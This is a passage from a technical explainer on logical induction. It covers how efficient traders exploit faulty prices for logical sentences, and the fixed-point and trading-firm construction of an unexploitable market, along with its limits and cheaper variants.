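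This combined version resembles a standard condition in mathematical finance, "no unbounded profit with bounded risk", which *On weak notions of no-arbitrage in a 1D general diffusion market* (2025) includes among the weaker no-arbitrage conditions. *Weak and strong no-arbitrage conditions for continuous financial markets* (2013) defines a market as violating the condition if there are strategies, each with losses limited to one unit, whose chance of gaining more than *m* does not shrink to zero as *m* grows. A gain that occurs only in a single world of probability zero doesn't violate the condition.

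Abram Demski, who works on logical uncertainty, has described a weaker criterion called weak logical induction, which constant prices can satisfy, but has not published the definition. Demski found the result about constant prices puzzling but not damaging, because what matters is a method that works for every deductive process. No constant list of prices works for every process, because if one process proves A and another refutes it, the list would have to price A at both $1 and $0.

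Demski also recalls a theorem, proved mostly by Sam Eisenstat, about methods that set prices from what a deductive process has proved so far. If such a method satisfies the weaker criterion for every deductive process, it also satisfies the original one, perhaps given further technical assumptions. The weaker criterion would then admit new price lists only where someone had fitted them to a particular process in advance.

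## Which faults in prices can an efficient trader exploit?

If a fast program can detect a pattern that the prices don't reflect, a trader can bet on that pattern. If no efficiently computable trader exploits a market, its prices must therefore eventually reflect every such pattern. Garrabrant and colleagues offer this as the intuition behind their results. They prove the results by assuming that a market has some fault forever and then describing a trader that exploits it.

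### Prices that never settle down

Suppose the price of a sentence A falls below 40 cents infinitely often and rises above 60 cents infinitely often. The buy-low, sell-high trader described earlier exploits this market. It buys only below 45 cents, sells only above 55 cents, and never holds more than one share.

Each time its holding goes from zero to one share and back, the trader gains at least 10 cents. The swings never end, so its cash grows without limit. Its net worth never drops below −45 cents, because it pays at most 45 cents for the share it holds. The deductive process doesn't have to settle A, since the trader takes its profit in cash. The trader is efficient because its program writes only three short lines for each day so far.

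The limit of one share is essential. Suppose a trader buys 10 shares at 40 cents and sells them at 60, then does the same with 100 shares, then 1,000, and so on. It makes a profit on every batch. But when it buys the 1,000 shares for $400, it has earned only $22, so it could be $378 down. After buying the next batch, it could be $3,778 down. Its possible losses have no limit, so it does not exploit the market.

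If the price of a sentence does not converge, it keeps falling below some level and rising above some higher one. A trader programmed with those two levels can exploit the market by buying below the lower level and selling above the higher one. So in an unexploitable market, the price of every sentence converges, including sentences that the axioms neither prove nor refute.

### Limiting prices that break the laws of probability

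Prices could converge to incoherent values. In the horse race, suppose the prices of "Red wins", "Blue wins" and "Red or Blue wins" tend to 30, 40 and 60 cents, and the process has proved that Red and Blue can't both win. From some day onwards, each price stays within a cent of its limit.

Every day from then on, a trader sells one share of each separate sentence and buys one share of the combined sentence. It receives at least 68 cents and pays at most 61, so it gains at least 7 cents a day. The payoffs cancel in every plausible world, so the trader risks nothing. Its program only has to print the same three orders each day, with the starting day written into it.

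Similar traders can exploit wrong prices for theorems and refutable sentences. If the price of a theorem tends to 95 cents, a trader can wait for the proof and then buy a share every day, gaining about 5 cents on each. If the price of a refutable sentence stays above zero, a trader can sell shares of it.

These cases are enough. As Garrabrant and colleagues explain, the logician Haim Gaifman showed in 1964 that prices come from a probability distribution over the consistent worlds if they meet three conditions:

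- every theorem costs $1;
- every refutable sentence costs nothing;
- if two sentences can't both be true, "one or the other" costs as much as the two together.

The limiting prices of an unexploitable market are therefore coherent in the full classical sense. This is the limit coherence theorem.

The theorem requires little of a reasoner on any particular day. A reasoner could price every sentence at $0 until the process proves it, then raise the price to $1, and it would eventually price every theorem correctly. It could also price "the program outputs 0 on input 7" and "the program outputs 1 on input 7" at $1 each until someone ran the program. Ruling out such behaviour requires traders that can profit from sentences before the process settles them.

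### Theorems that are easy to list but slow to prove

Suppose a program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, but the axioms don't prove this in general. Let Sₙ be the sentence "the program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on input *n*". Each Sₙ has a proof, because one can run the program on input *n* and check. The program is very slow, so the process doesn't prove Sₙ until day 10ⁿ, but writing Sₙ down takes almost no time.

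By the provability induction theorem, the price of Sₙ on day *n* must tend to $1 in an unexploitable market. The same holds for any sequence of theorems that an efficient program can list at a rate of one per day.

To see why, suppose that the price of the day's sentence is 90 cents or less on infinitely many days. A trader can exploit this with a ramp that asks for a whole share at 90 cents or less, nothing at 95 cents or more, and a fraction in between. It also follows a rule that at most one share may be open at a time, meaning that the sentence may still be unsettled. If *b*ₙ is the part of a share that this rule still allows, the order on day *n* is

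*T*ₙ = *b*ₙ × min(1, max(0, 20 × (0.95 − Pₙ(Sₙ)))),

where *b*ₙ is 1 minus the total of the earlier purchases that may still be open.

The trader identifies these purchases with the "maybe open" check described earlier. The check is quick and never marks an unproved sentence as settled, but it often marks settled sentences late.

In the table, the check confirms Sₙ on day 2 × 10ⁿ, twice as late as the proof. The day's sentence costs 92 cents on day 1 and 80 cents on every later day.

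| Day | Event | Shares that may be open | Lowest plausible net worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Trader buys 0.6 of S₁ | 0.6 | −55.2 cents |
| 2 | Trader buys 0.4 of S₂ | 1.0 | −87.2 cents |
| 10 | Process proves S₁ | 1.0 | −27.2 cents |
| 20 | Check confirms S₁, and trader buys 0.6 of S₂₀ | 1.0 | −75.2 cents |
| 100 | Process proves S₂ | 1.0 | −35.2 cents |
| 200 | Check confirms S₂, and trader buys 0.4 of S₂₀₀ | 1.0 | −67.2 cents |
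| 10²⁰ | Process proves S₂₀ | 1.0 | −7.2 cents |
| 2 × 10²⁰ | Check confirms S₂₀, and trader buys 0.6 of that day's sentence | 1.0 | −55.2 cents |

Every share the trader buys at 80 cents eventually adds 20 cents to its net worth. Even at the highest price it will pay, just under 95 cents, it gains more than 5 cents a share. Its net worth can't fall below −95 cents, because only an open share can turn out to be worthless and the trader never holds more than one.

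The trader's computing time doesn't depend on the length of the proofs. On day *n* it checks up to *n* earlier sentences at about *n*² steps each, or about *n*³ steps. To rebuild its past orders, it repeats this work for every earlier day, which brings the total to about *n*⁴/4 steps, plus the time to write the sentences.

### Why a long wait does not save the market

The gaps between purchases in this example soon exceed the age of the universe, but the definition of exploitation has no time limit. The process eventually proves every sentence on the list, and the check eventually confirms it, so the trader always gets its money back with a profit and can buy again.

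Once the trader's money is free, it stays free until the trader makes another purchase. The trader can therefore buy the next bargain, even if the market has so far offered bargains only while the money was tied up. If there is no next bargain, the fault did not last forever.

A long wait defeats a trader that keeps buying before its earlier investments have paid off, as in the powers of 7 example. The trader can avoid this by limiting how much it has invested at any one time. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a market is exploitable if an efficient trader can find an endless supply of investments in it, all above some minimum size and each guaranteeing at least a fixed rate of return. The trader in their proof can reuse its money even before an investment has finished. Suppose an investment involves trading ten shares and will eventually gain at least $3. The trader waits until it has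 at most one share left to trade and a guaranteed profit of at least $2 so far. It can then reinvest, because the last share can lose at most $1, which leaves at least $1 of profit.

Such investments can pay off without any proof, because a trader can sell when the price rises. Suppose the price of the sentence for day *n* always reaches 70 cents at some later time, perhaps only briefly. If the market charged less than 50 cents for that sentence on day *n*, for infinitely many *n*, a trader could buy at that price and sell as the price rose toward 70. The price on day *n* must therefore end up close to 70 cents or higher as *n* grows. Garrabrant and colleagues call this preemptive learning.

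Checking the *n*th sentence on the *n*th day is an arbitrary choice. A program that can write Sₙ in polynomial time can also write the sentence numbered *n*² by day *n*, so the price of that sentence on day *n* must also tend to $1. None of these results gives a date by which the prices must be accurate.

The trader's program contains no proof that everything on its list is true. Other traders lose money by buying from lists that contain infinitely many false sentences. The market must prevent any of these traders from exploiting it, so it must learn to set high prices for sentences on the lists that keep turning out to be right. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy learning to trust the formulas that Srinivasa Ramanujan produced without proofs. After verifying enough of them, Hardy had good reason to believe the next one before he could prove it.

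### Persistent bias on sentences that look random

Let Dₙ be the sentence "the digit of pi at position 10^(10ⁿ) is a 7". (Garrabrant and colleagues use positions that grow even faster.) If these digits behave like random ones, about a tenth of the sentences are true, but an efficient trader does not have time to compute which ones. Suppose the market price of each is 6 cents.

The theorem about such sentences calls a list that "looks random" pseudorandom. A list is pseudorandom with a frequency of 10% if the axioms settle every sentence on it and every rule that keeps picking sentences from it forever finds that a tenth of its picks are true in the long run. A rule may use the market's prices, subject to the same limits as a trader's orders, and may pick fractions of a sentence.

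A trader can exploit the low price with the same method as before but a different ramp. It buys a whole share at 6 cents or less and nothing at 8 cents or more, and it never holds more than one share that may still be open. Its purchases are a rule for picking sentences, so in the long run a tenth of its shares pay a dollar. At 6 cents each, a hundred shares cost $6 and pay about $10, an average profit of 4 cents a share.

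The risk is different here because a settled share can lose. The first 50 shares might all be worthless, which would cost the trader $3. But eventually the proportion of winners stays above 9%, and the trader never pays more than 8 cents a share. From then on, its net worth in every plausible world is at least

−$1 + $0.01 × (number of shares bought so far).

The dollar covers the shares that may still be open. Only finitely many purchases come before that point, so the total loss is limited, though nobody can give the limit in advance. The program does the same work as the one that buys theorems, so it is also efficient.

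If the market charged 15 cents instead, a similar trader could profit by selling. The price of Dₙ on day *n* must therefore tend to 10 cents. More generally, if an efficient program can write a pseudorandom list of sentences, their prices must tend to the frequency of true sentences in the list. A list of theorems is pseudorandom with a frequency of 100%, and Garrabrant and colleagues prove provability induction as a special case of this result.

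If 7s were more common on even-numbered days, the list would not be pseudorandom, because a rule could pick those days. A price of 10 cents every day would then be a fault, since a trader could buy on even days and sell on odd ones.

Some unpredictable lists have no long-run frequency. Suppose the sentences come in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. Each cluster depends on a different hard-to-compute digit of pi, and its sentences are all true if the digit is even and all false if it is odd. After the cluster of 1,000, at least 90% of the sentences so far are true if that cluster was true, and at most 10% if it was false. A reasoner that can't predict the digits should price every sentence at 50 cents, even though its prices will look badly calibrated on most days.

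Garrabrant and colleagues extend the theorem to such cases by considering only patient rules, which pick a limited amount while earlier picks are unsettled. The one-share limit already makes the trader patient. If the process settles a cluster only after the cluster ends, the trader can buy at most one share within it, so large clusters count no more than small ones. If half the picks are true under every patient rule, the price must tend to 50 cents.

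### Patterns that take too long to compute

When the market charges 10 cents for Dₙ, the price is 90 cents too low if the digit is a 7 and 10 cents too high if it isn't. A trader with enough time could compute the digit and buy only when it is a 7, making 90 cents each time. If no efficient trader can pick out the 7s more reliably than chance, the market can charge 10 cents for each new digit forever. The price of any one sentence tends to $0 or $1 once the process settles it, but every day brings a new digit that is harder to compute.

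An even larger error occurs with sentences about the market's own prices. The forum post *the set of logical inductors is not convex* considers the sentence Lₙ, "the price of Lₙ on day *n* is less than 50 cents". Arithmetic has standard methods for writing sentences that refer to themselves. If the price is below 50 cents, Lₙ is true and a share is worth a dollar. Otherwise, Lₙ is false and a share is worth nothing, so the price is wrong by at least 50 cents in either case.

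An efficient trader can use the price of Lₙ in its formulas. If that price were repeatedly 45 cents, the trader could buy and make 55 cents a share. But its orders have to change continuously with the price, so it can't switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents. An unexploitable market avoids these losses because its prices for Lₙ tend to 50 cents, and a continuous formula can't reliably distinguish prices just below 50 cents from prices just above it.

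A slower trader could compute the price exactly before writing its order. The post describes a second market that even traders with enough time to do this cannot exploit. Lₙ still refers to the price in the first market, and the second market's prices for Lₙ tend to $1 when it is true and to $0 when it is false. Both markets pass the efficient-trader test, even though the first market's price for Lₙ is wrong by about 50 cents every day.

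The average of the two markets fails the test. It prices Lₙ at about 75 cents when the sentence is true and about 25 cents when it is false, so an efficient trader can tell from the price which is the case without computing the answer itself. The trader buys one share near 75 cents or sells one near 25, waits for the process to settle the sentence, and repeats. It makes about 25 cents each time, with about 75 cents at risk.

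With unlimited computing time, a trader could exploit even a market whose prices take very long to compute. Every market is computable, so the trader could compute the price of Lₙ in advance and always bet on the right side. Svozil (2026), in *Computable Countermarkets and the Limits of Universal Trading*, proves a similar result for ordinary asset prices. If a program generates the prices and they change at every step, another program can compute each change in advance and profit from it. But for every trading program there is also a computable series of prices on which it never makes an overall gain, so the trader has to be chosen to suit the market.

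### Relations that no fast program lists

Traders can also exploit prices that violate a relation between sentences, even if they can't predict which of the sentences are true. For the program that always outputs 0, 1 or 2, the market on day *n* prices three sentences, one for each possible output on input *n*. If each costs 30 cents, a trader can buy one share of each for 90 cents. Once it is settled that, in every plausible world, exactly one of them is true, the trader has a sure profit of 10 cents. If it holds only one set of shares at a time, it never risks more than 90 cents.

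The three prices must therefore add up to nearly a dollar in the long run, even if no efficient trader can predict the output. Garrabrant and colleagues prove the same for any linear relation that an efficient program can list. For example, if exactly three of seven sentences are true each day, the seven prices must add up to nearly $3.

To exploit incoherent prices, a trader has to identify which sentences are logically related. Suppose a slow program takes strings of bits as inputs. For each length *n*, exactly one other string gives the same output as the string of *n* zeros, and finding it takes about 2ⁿ steps. "The output for the zeros is even" and "the output for the matching string is even" are then either both true or both false, but on day *n* the market price might be 40 cents for one and 60 cents for the other.

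A trader with the matching string could buy one sentence, sell the other and keep 20 cents. An efficient trader doesn't have time to find the string on day *n* and can't write orders for all 2ⁿ candidates, so such gaps could appear every day without making the market exploitable. By about day 2ⁿ, the trader has time to find the string, so the gap between the two prices at that point must tend to zero as *n* grows.

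The theorems guarantee only that the prices of any single pair agree in the limit. A trader can store one matching string in its program and trade that pair every day, so the two prices can't converge to different limits. But they could stay at 40 and 60 cents for a million years before they converge.

### General laws

An unexploitable market eventually charges nearly $1 for each individual case of "the program outputs 0, 1 or 2". But the axioms don't prove that the program does this on every input, and the limiting price of an unproved sentence must stay below $1. The price of the general law therefore doesn't approach $1, however many cases the process confirms.

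Gaifman proposed the opposite requirement, that a reasoner's confidence in a general law should approach certainty as it sees more of the law's instances, provided it eventually sees every one. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't meet this requirement, and note that no computable method can both meet it and be coherent in the limit. The law in this example is true, so a limiting price of $1 would be correct, but it would still make the market exploitable.

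## Can prices that no efficient trader exploits be computed?

If efficient traders could exploit every market, the results so far would apply to no market. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that some markets cannot be exploited this way, by describing a program that computes one for any deductive process. Each day the program works out many traders' orders as formulas containing that day's prices, then looks for prices at which the combined orders can gain almost nothing. Such prices exist only because the formulas are continuous.

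### Why orders can't be allowed to jump

Suppose L is the sentence "today's price of L is below 50 cents", which refers to itself like those in the previous section. A trader buys one share of L if it costs less than 50 cents, and otherwise sells one. If the price is 49 cents, L is true, and the trader pays 49 cents for a share worth a dollar. If the price is 50 cents, L is false, and the trader receives 50 cents for a share worth nothing. The trader trades at every price and always gains at least 50 cents.

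Because of the jump, the market can't keep the trader's possible gain small even with an ordinary sentence A. At any price below 50 cents, the trader gains more than 50 cents if A is true, and at any other price it gains at least 50 cents if A is false. With A the trader might still guess wrong and lose, but with L the price determines whether the sentence is true, so the trader is right every time.

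Now suppose the trader orders 100 × (0.5 − *p*) shares at price *p*, up to a maximum of one share either way. It buys a share at 49 cents, sells one at 51 cents, and orders nothing at 50 cents. A price of 50 cents is still badly wrong, since L is then false and worthless, but the trader has no position and gains nothing from the error. A steeper formula would make no difference, because a continuous order that is positive at one price and negative at another must be zero somewhere in between.

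Garrabrant and colleagues interpret continuity as a limit on how precisely a trader can read prices. For any formula, a small enough change in price has almost no effect on the order.

### The fixed-point lemma

With several sentences, the order for one can depend on the prices of the others, so a price change that stops trade in A might restart it in B. The fixed-point lemma handles all the prices together. It guarantees that, for any strategy for day *n* and any prices on earlier days, some list of prices for day *n* leaves the strategy with no gain in any world. A world here is any assignment of truth values, including impossible ones in which A and not-A are both true.

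To prove it, take the sentences in which the strategy trades. If there are *m* of them, their prices are a point in an *m*-dimensional cube, with each coordinate between 0 and 1. Now adjust every price by this rule:

new price = max(0, min(1, old price + number of shares ordered)).

The number of shares is what the strategy orders at the old prices, and it is negative for a sale. The sum mixes dollars with shares, so it has no economic meaning. But Fletcher (2017) explains in *Existence Proof of Logical Inductor* that it raises the price of whatever the strategy would buy and lowers the price of whatever it would sell.

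Because the orders are continuous, the adjustment is a continuous map from the cube to itself. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem says that every such map leaves at least one point where it was. (In one dimension, this means that a continuous curve from the left side of a square to the right side must touch the diagonal.) At a fixed point the adjustment changes no price, so one of three things must be true of each sentence:

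- the strategy orders no shares of it;
- the strategy buys it at $1, the most a share can be worth;
- the strategy sells it at $0, the least a share can be worth.

None of these can produce a gain, whether the sentence is true or false. The strategy's total gain is the sum of its gains on the separate sentences, so it can't be above zero either.

Suppose two traders order shares in the same sentence. The first orders 0.5(0.9 − *p*) shares, so it buys below 90 cents and sells above. The second orders 0.25(0.3 − *p*) shares, so it buys below 30 cents and sells above. Together they order 0.75(0.7 − *p*) shares, which is zero at 70 cents. At that price, the first trader in effect buys a tenth of a share from the second, and the market takes no risk. The price is an average of 90 and 30 cents in which 90 counts twice as much, because the first trader's order responds twice as strongly to the price.

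In this example, repeating the adjustment moves a starting price of 50 cents to 65 cents, then to 68.75, and so on towards the answer, 70. But repetition doesn't always work. If A costs *a* and not-not-A costs *b*, the double-negation trader described earlier orders *b* − *a* shares of A and *a* − *b* shares of not-not-A. Adding these orders to the prices swaps the two prices, so repeating the adjustment from 50 and 60 cents would swap them forever. The fixed points are the lists in which the two prices are equal. Brouwer's theorem guarantees that a fixed point exists but doesn't give a way to reach one.

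### Searching for the prices

A fixed point may also be irrational. For example, a trader that orders 1 − 2*p*² shares stops trading at 1/√2, or about 70.7 cents. A market has to post rational prices, so the program only approximates a fixed point. On day *n*, it accepts prices at which the strategy gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars in any world.

By continuity, all prices close enough to a fixed point meet this requirement, and some of them are rational. The program therefore tries finite lists of rational prices one by one until one passes. To test a list, it calculates the orders at those prices and adds up the gains for each combination of truth values. There are finitely many combinations to check because the strategy trades in finitely many sentences.

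The requirement becomes stricter each day. On day 3, the allowed gain is 12.5 cents. In the example with two traders, a price of 50 cents would pass, because they would together buy 0.15 of a share and gain at most 7.5 cents. On day 10 the allowed gain is about a tenth of a cent, and only prices between roughly 69.6 and 70.2 cents pass. (Fletcher describes the strategy as buying only at prices above 1 − 2⁻ⁿ and selling only below 2⁻ⁿ. That is too strict, since the limit applies to the gain and a small purchase at 50 cents can satisfy it.)

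The allowed gains are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which add up to less than a dollar no matter how long trading continues. A program that knows a trader's strategy each day can therefore post prices that the trader never exploits, whatever the deductive process proves. But the market has to withstand every efficient trader, so the program needs a single trader that can stand in for them all.

### Budgets

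Garrabrant and colleagues call this combined trader the trading firm. It has to exploit the market whenever any efficient trader does. They build it from a numbered list of all efficient traders, made by pairing every program with every polynomial time limit. Trader *k* joins the firm on day *k*, so the firm has only *n* traders on day *n*.

The firm can't simply add up their orders. If one trader gained a dollar a day and another lost two dollars a day, the firm would lose a dollar a day even though one of its traders was exploiting the market. Each trader therefore gets a budget of *b* dollars, which the program enforces with two rules:

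1. If the trader's original orders would have put it *b* dollars or more down on any earlier day, in any world plausible on that day, it makes no further trades.
2. Otherwise, the program compares the amount that today's order could lose in each plausible world with the money the trader has left in that world, which is *b* plus its net worth so far. If the loss would be too large in some world, the program scales down the whole order until the trader can afford it in every world.

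Suppose a trader with a budget of $3 has bought four shares of A at 50 cents each, so it will have $1 left if A is false. It now orders eight more shares at the same price. That order could lose another $4, so the program cuts it to a quarter of its size, or two shares. If A is false, the trader then loses exactly $3.

From the next day on, the trader is barred from trading, because its original orders would have lost it $6 in a plausible world. The ban applies even if the process proves A that day and the purchases turn out profitable. This rule is strict, but the firm also includes copies of the same trader with larger budgets.

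Today's possible loss depends on today's prices, so the reduction in rule 2 must also be a formula of those prices. The program can write this formula with the permitted operations because the earlier prices are known numbers and only finitely many combinations of truth values matter. The reduced orders are therefore still continuous.

These budgets are also the only part of the calculation that depends on the deductive process. The search for prices takes no account of logic. When the process proves a theorem, it rules out the worlds in which the theorem is false. Traders that bought the theorem lost money in those worlds, so they now have more to spend. Traders that sold it are left with only the worlds in which they lost money.

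### Adding up the traders

Nobody can say in advance how much a trader needs to risk before it profits. The firm therefore includes a copy of each trader for each whole-dollar budget, and multiplies the orders of trader *k* with budget *b* by 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ.

| | $1 budget | $2 budget | $3 budget | All budgets together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trader 1 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 | 1/2 |
| Trader 2 | 1/8 | 1/16 | 1/32 | 1/4 |
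| Trader 3 | 1/16 | 1/32 | 1/64 | 1/8 |

Although there are infinitely many budgets, the program can add up the orders in finite time. On any day it can calculate an amount larger than any of the firm's traders could have lost so far. A trader's copies with budgets above that amount all place the same unreduced order, so the program adds their weights and counts the order once.

The weights also limit the firm's losses. A copy with a budget of *b* dollars can lose at most *b* dollars, which costs the firm at most *b* × 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ dollars. Over all traders and budgets, these losses add up to at most $2.

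In the earlier example, the 90-cent trader's order was multiplied by 0.5 and the 30-cent trader's by 0.25. These are the total weights of traders 1 and 2, so if those two place orders of 0.9 − *p* and 0.3 − *p* and no budget restricts them, a price of 70 cents balances the firm. If the two traders were listed the other way round, the price would be 50 cents. The early prices therefore depend on the arbitrary order in which the traders are listed.

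Losses reduce this dependence. Suppose the market prices a similar sentence every day, most turn out to be false, and the 90-cent trader loses $3 in total. Its copies with budgets of $1, $2 and $3 have stopped trading, so its weight has fallen from 1/2 to 1/16. If the 30-cent trader still has its full weight, the balancing price is now 42 cents. Each further dollar the 90-cent trader loses halves its weight.

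A trader's weight never rises, but a trader that has made money can afford larger orders, and these move the price more.

### The whole algorithm

On day *n*, the program does the following:

1. It runs the first *n* traders on the list, each within its own time limit, to get their strategies.
2. It applies the budgets, using the prices from earlier days and the sentences proved by day *n*.
3. It multiplies the results by their weights and adds them up to get the firm's strategy.
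4. It searches for prices at which the firm gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars in any world, and posts them. Every sentence in which the firm doesn't trade costs $0.

The firm's strategy and the market's prices depend on each other. This isn't circular, because the program needs only the earlier prices to write the strategy and leaves today's prices as symbols until step 4.

Suppose some efficient trader, number *k* on the list, exploited this market. Starting on day *k* would change its net worth by only a limited amount, so it would still exploit the market. Its losses would be limited, so for some whole number *b*, the copy with budget *b* would never have to reduce an order. That copy would make unlimited gains, and the firm would receive a fixed fraction of them, 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ. The rest of the firm could lose at most $2, so the firm's gains would also be unlimited. But the search always keeps the firm's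 gains below $1, so no efficient trader exploits the market.

The proof also limits how much each trader can win. Suppose trader 20, from the day it joins, never needs a budget of more than $10. The firm receives 2⁻³⁰ of trader 20's gains, loses at most $2 on everything else, and never gets a dollar ahead. So trader 20 can never be more than 3 × 2³⁰ dollars ahead, about $3.2 billion. The criterion allows the market this loss because it is finite.

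### Why the market must be slower than its traders

This program is extremely slow. Running the traders alone eventually takes longer than any fixed polynomial in *n*, because the list keeps adding traders whose time limits are higher powers of *n*. Searching for prices takes much longer still. If the firm traded in 20 sentences and the program considered only whole-cent prices, there would be about 10⁴⁰ price lists, and about a million combinations of truth values to check for each. Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical", and they don't give a running time because it depends on the order in which the program lists traders and prices.

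A better search could save a lot of time, but it could not make the whole market run in polynomial time. The sentence about its own price shows why, if the theory can express facts about what programs compute, as Peano arithmetic can.

As before, let Lₙ be the version of this sentence for day *n*, and suppose that some program computes the market's price for Lₙ on day *n* in time polynomial in *n*. A trader can include a copy of that program. Each day the trader runs the copy to get the exact price. It then writes the order "buy one share of Lₙ" if the price is below 50 cents, and "sell one share of Lₙ" otherwise.

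These are the same orders that caused the problem at the start, but here they are allowed. Continuity restricts how the formula responds to the price, and this formula is the constant 1 or −1. The trader's program makes the abrupt decision before it writes the formula. Changing its price doesn't help the market, because the copy computes the price that the market actually posts.

| Price of Lₙ | Is Lₙ true? | Order | Final gain | Possible loss before the process settles Lₙ |
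|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 cents | Yes | Buy | 80 cents | 20 cents |
| 49 cents | Yes | Buy | 51 cents | 49 cents |
| 50 cents | No | Sell | 50 cents | 50 cents |
| 90 cents | No | Sell | 90 cents | 10 cents |

The process eventually settles every Lₙ, since a proof only has to follow the market's calculation to its end. If the trader keeps at most one share open at a time, it never risks more than 50 cents, and it gains at least 50 cents each time the process settles one of its sentences. Its net worth therefore has a lower bound but no upper bound. Any market that prices Lₙ this quickly fails the test, even if it prices everything else extremely slowly.

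The traders in Garrabrant and colleagues' market can also contain copies of the market's program, but they run out of time before the copies compute today's price, while the market has enough time to run the traders. Svozil finds the same asymmetry with ordinary share prices, where the two sides can't both benefit from having each other's program because only one of them can respond last.

Svozil's price series makes a given trader lose by falling 10% whenever the trader's program holds shares and rising 10% whenever it has sold short. If the program holds one share for the first period, is one share short for the second and then stops, a price that starts at 100 goes to 90, then 99, then 108.9. The program loses 10 and then 9. Setting these prices doesn't require a fixed point, because the program takes its position before the next price appears. In logical induction, by contrast, the trader's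 order depends on the price the market is about to set.

### How the market prices such sentences

In the slow market, the price of Lₙ tends to 50 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if the threshold in Lₙ is 80 cents instead, the price tends to 80 cents.

They explain that in the 80-cent version, the price has to be so close to 80 cents that efficient traders can't tell which side it is on, and it must seem to them to be below 80 cents about 80% of the time. If an efficient trader could pick out days on which the price was below 80 cents more often than that, it could buy on those days at about 80 cents and profit. If it could pick out days on which the price was below 80 cents less often, it could profit by selling. The proportion of these sentences that are true therefore keeps returning close to 80%, although it need not settle there.

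A person would face the same difficulty if a machine could read their beliefs exactly. Suppose they consider the claim "At 10 a.m. tomorrow, I will give this claim a probability below 80%." If they become confident that the claim is true, their probability rises above 80% and makes it false. If they become confident that it is false, their probability drops below 80% and makes it true. The only stable response is to keep their probability so close to 80% that they can't tell what the machine will report.

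The last few digits of the market's price must therefore look random to every efficient trader, which is impossible if a fast program computes the price.

### No program can say how long to wait

A logical inductor's price for every theorem tends to $1, but Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no program can compute when these prices become reliable if the inductor's theory can describe what programs compute. Such a program would take any sentence and any margin, such as two cents, and output a day. If the sentence was a theorem, its price would have to be within the margin of $1 on every later day. For other sentences, the program could output any day.

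The proof uses the imagined program to find out whether an arbitrary sentence S is a theorem. Two searches run side by side:

- one looks through all possible proofs for a proof of S;
- the other tries smaller and smaller margins, and for each one looks for a price of S that is still at least that far below $1 after the day the program named.

If S is a theorem, the proof search eventually succeeds. The price search never does, because the program's promise holds for theorems.

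If S is not a theorem, there is no proof to find, but its limiting price is below $1, as we saw with the trader that sells such sentences. If the limit is 97 cents, the price eventually stays below 98 cents, so a price search with a margin of two cents finds a late day on which S is still too cheap. The same works for a limit of 99.9999 cents, with a smaller margin.

So one of the two searches always stops, and which one stops shows whether S is a theorem. No program can decide this for every sentence, so the program that named the days can't exist.

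For each theorem and margin, there is a day after which the price stays within that margin of $1. Someone might be able to prove when that day comes for a particular market and sentence. The result rules out only a general method for finding it, so a price that has stayed at 99 cents for a million days doesn't guarantee that the sentence is provable.

There is presumably also a trade-off between how long a market takes to compute each day's prices and how many days its prices take to converge, which Garrabrant and colleagues leave for others to work out.

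### Cheaper relatives of the algorithm

The search is much easier when the forecaster sets only one price at a time. In defensive forecasting, a related method, the forecaster also chooses a probability at which a continuous test of its errors equals zero. If the test is positive at 0 and negative at 1, the forecaster can check 0.5, keep the half of the interval where the sign changes, and repeat. Twenty steps find the probability to within a millionth.

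*In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (2025) reports that, even with this kind of approximate search, the method guarantees an error of at most a constant divided by √*T* after *T* forecasts. A hundred times as many forecasts therefore reduce the guaranteed error to a tenth. Logical induction lacks an explicit rate of this sort.

Defensive forecasting can find balancing prices quickly because it solves an easier problem than logical induction does. It protects its forecasts against a family of tests that the forecaster chooses in advance, and it learns from outcomes as they arrive. A logical inductor has to withstand every efficient trader, price many related sentences together, and cope with sentences that may stay unsettled for an extremely long time. The speed of defensive forecasting therefore doesn't show that balancing prices can be computed quickly for a whole logical inductor.

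The forum post *bounded oracle induction* keeps the broad range of traders and replaces the search with a hypothetical device called a bounded reflective oracle. The oracle reports whether a program that runs within a time limit outputs 1 with probability greater than *p*. The program may itself consult the oracle. If the probability is exactly *p*, the oracle may answer at random, which helps it avoid contradictions, as continuity does for prices.

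The market in this version is a program that outputs a random world, and the price of a sentence is the probability that the sentence is true in that world. To produce a world, the program usually picks a trader and a budget at random, with larger budgets less likely, and gets a sentence from the trader. It then draws a world from its own distribution, restricted to worlds where the sentence is true. Occasionally it picks a world completely at random instead, so that no world has probability zero. The distribution is defined in terms of itself, and the oracle supplies answers that make the definition consistent.

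Naming a sentence has the same effect as spending a dollar on shares of it. If a share costs 25 cents, a dollar buys four, and the trader gains $3 if the sentence is true and loses $1 if it is false. Since the prices come from a single probability distribution over worlds, they obey the laws of probability for "and", "or" and "not" every day, whereas the original algorithm guarantees this only in the limit.

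With the oracle, the market's program takes a number of steps polynomial in the traders' time limit and the number of bits in each world. The program uses the oracle, for instance, to decide whether any world makes a given sentence true, by checking whether a completely random world does so with more than a tiny probability. Deciding whether such a world exists is the satisfiability problem, so no polynomial-time program can replace the oracle if P and NP differ.

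The post states that no trader within the time limit exploits this market, and leaves the proof to a follow-up post. But traders in this version can't lose more than a dollar a day, whereas traders in the original version can stake any amount that their total risk allows. Almost all the traders in Garrabrant and colleagues' proofs already fit this restriction, but two would need changes, including the one used to show that a logical inductor's conditional probabilities also form a logical inductor. The post conjectures, but does not prove, that suitable replacements exist. If they do, the oracle version would have all the same properties as the original.

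## Why polynomial time, and what changes under another limit?

Garrabrant and colleagues point out that the algorithm in the previous section needs only a program that lists the traders and a program that lists the proved sentences, so it does not depend on polynomial time. Given a list of linear-time traders, whose running time on day *n* is at most a constant times *n*, it produces a market that no linear-time trader exploits. The same is true of exponential-time traders.

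The algorithm needs some time limit so that it can stop traders that exceed it. Without one, it would have to list exactly the traders that eventually finish, and no program can always determine which ones will. If the market waited for a trader that never finished, it would never post another price.

### What the proofs need

Garrabrant and colleagues chose polynomial time for its convenient "closure properties", which means that combining polynomial-time programs in the usual ways gives another polynomial-time program.

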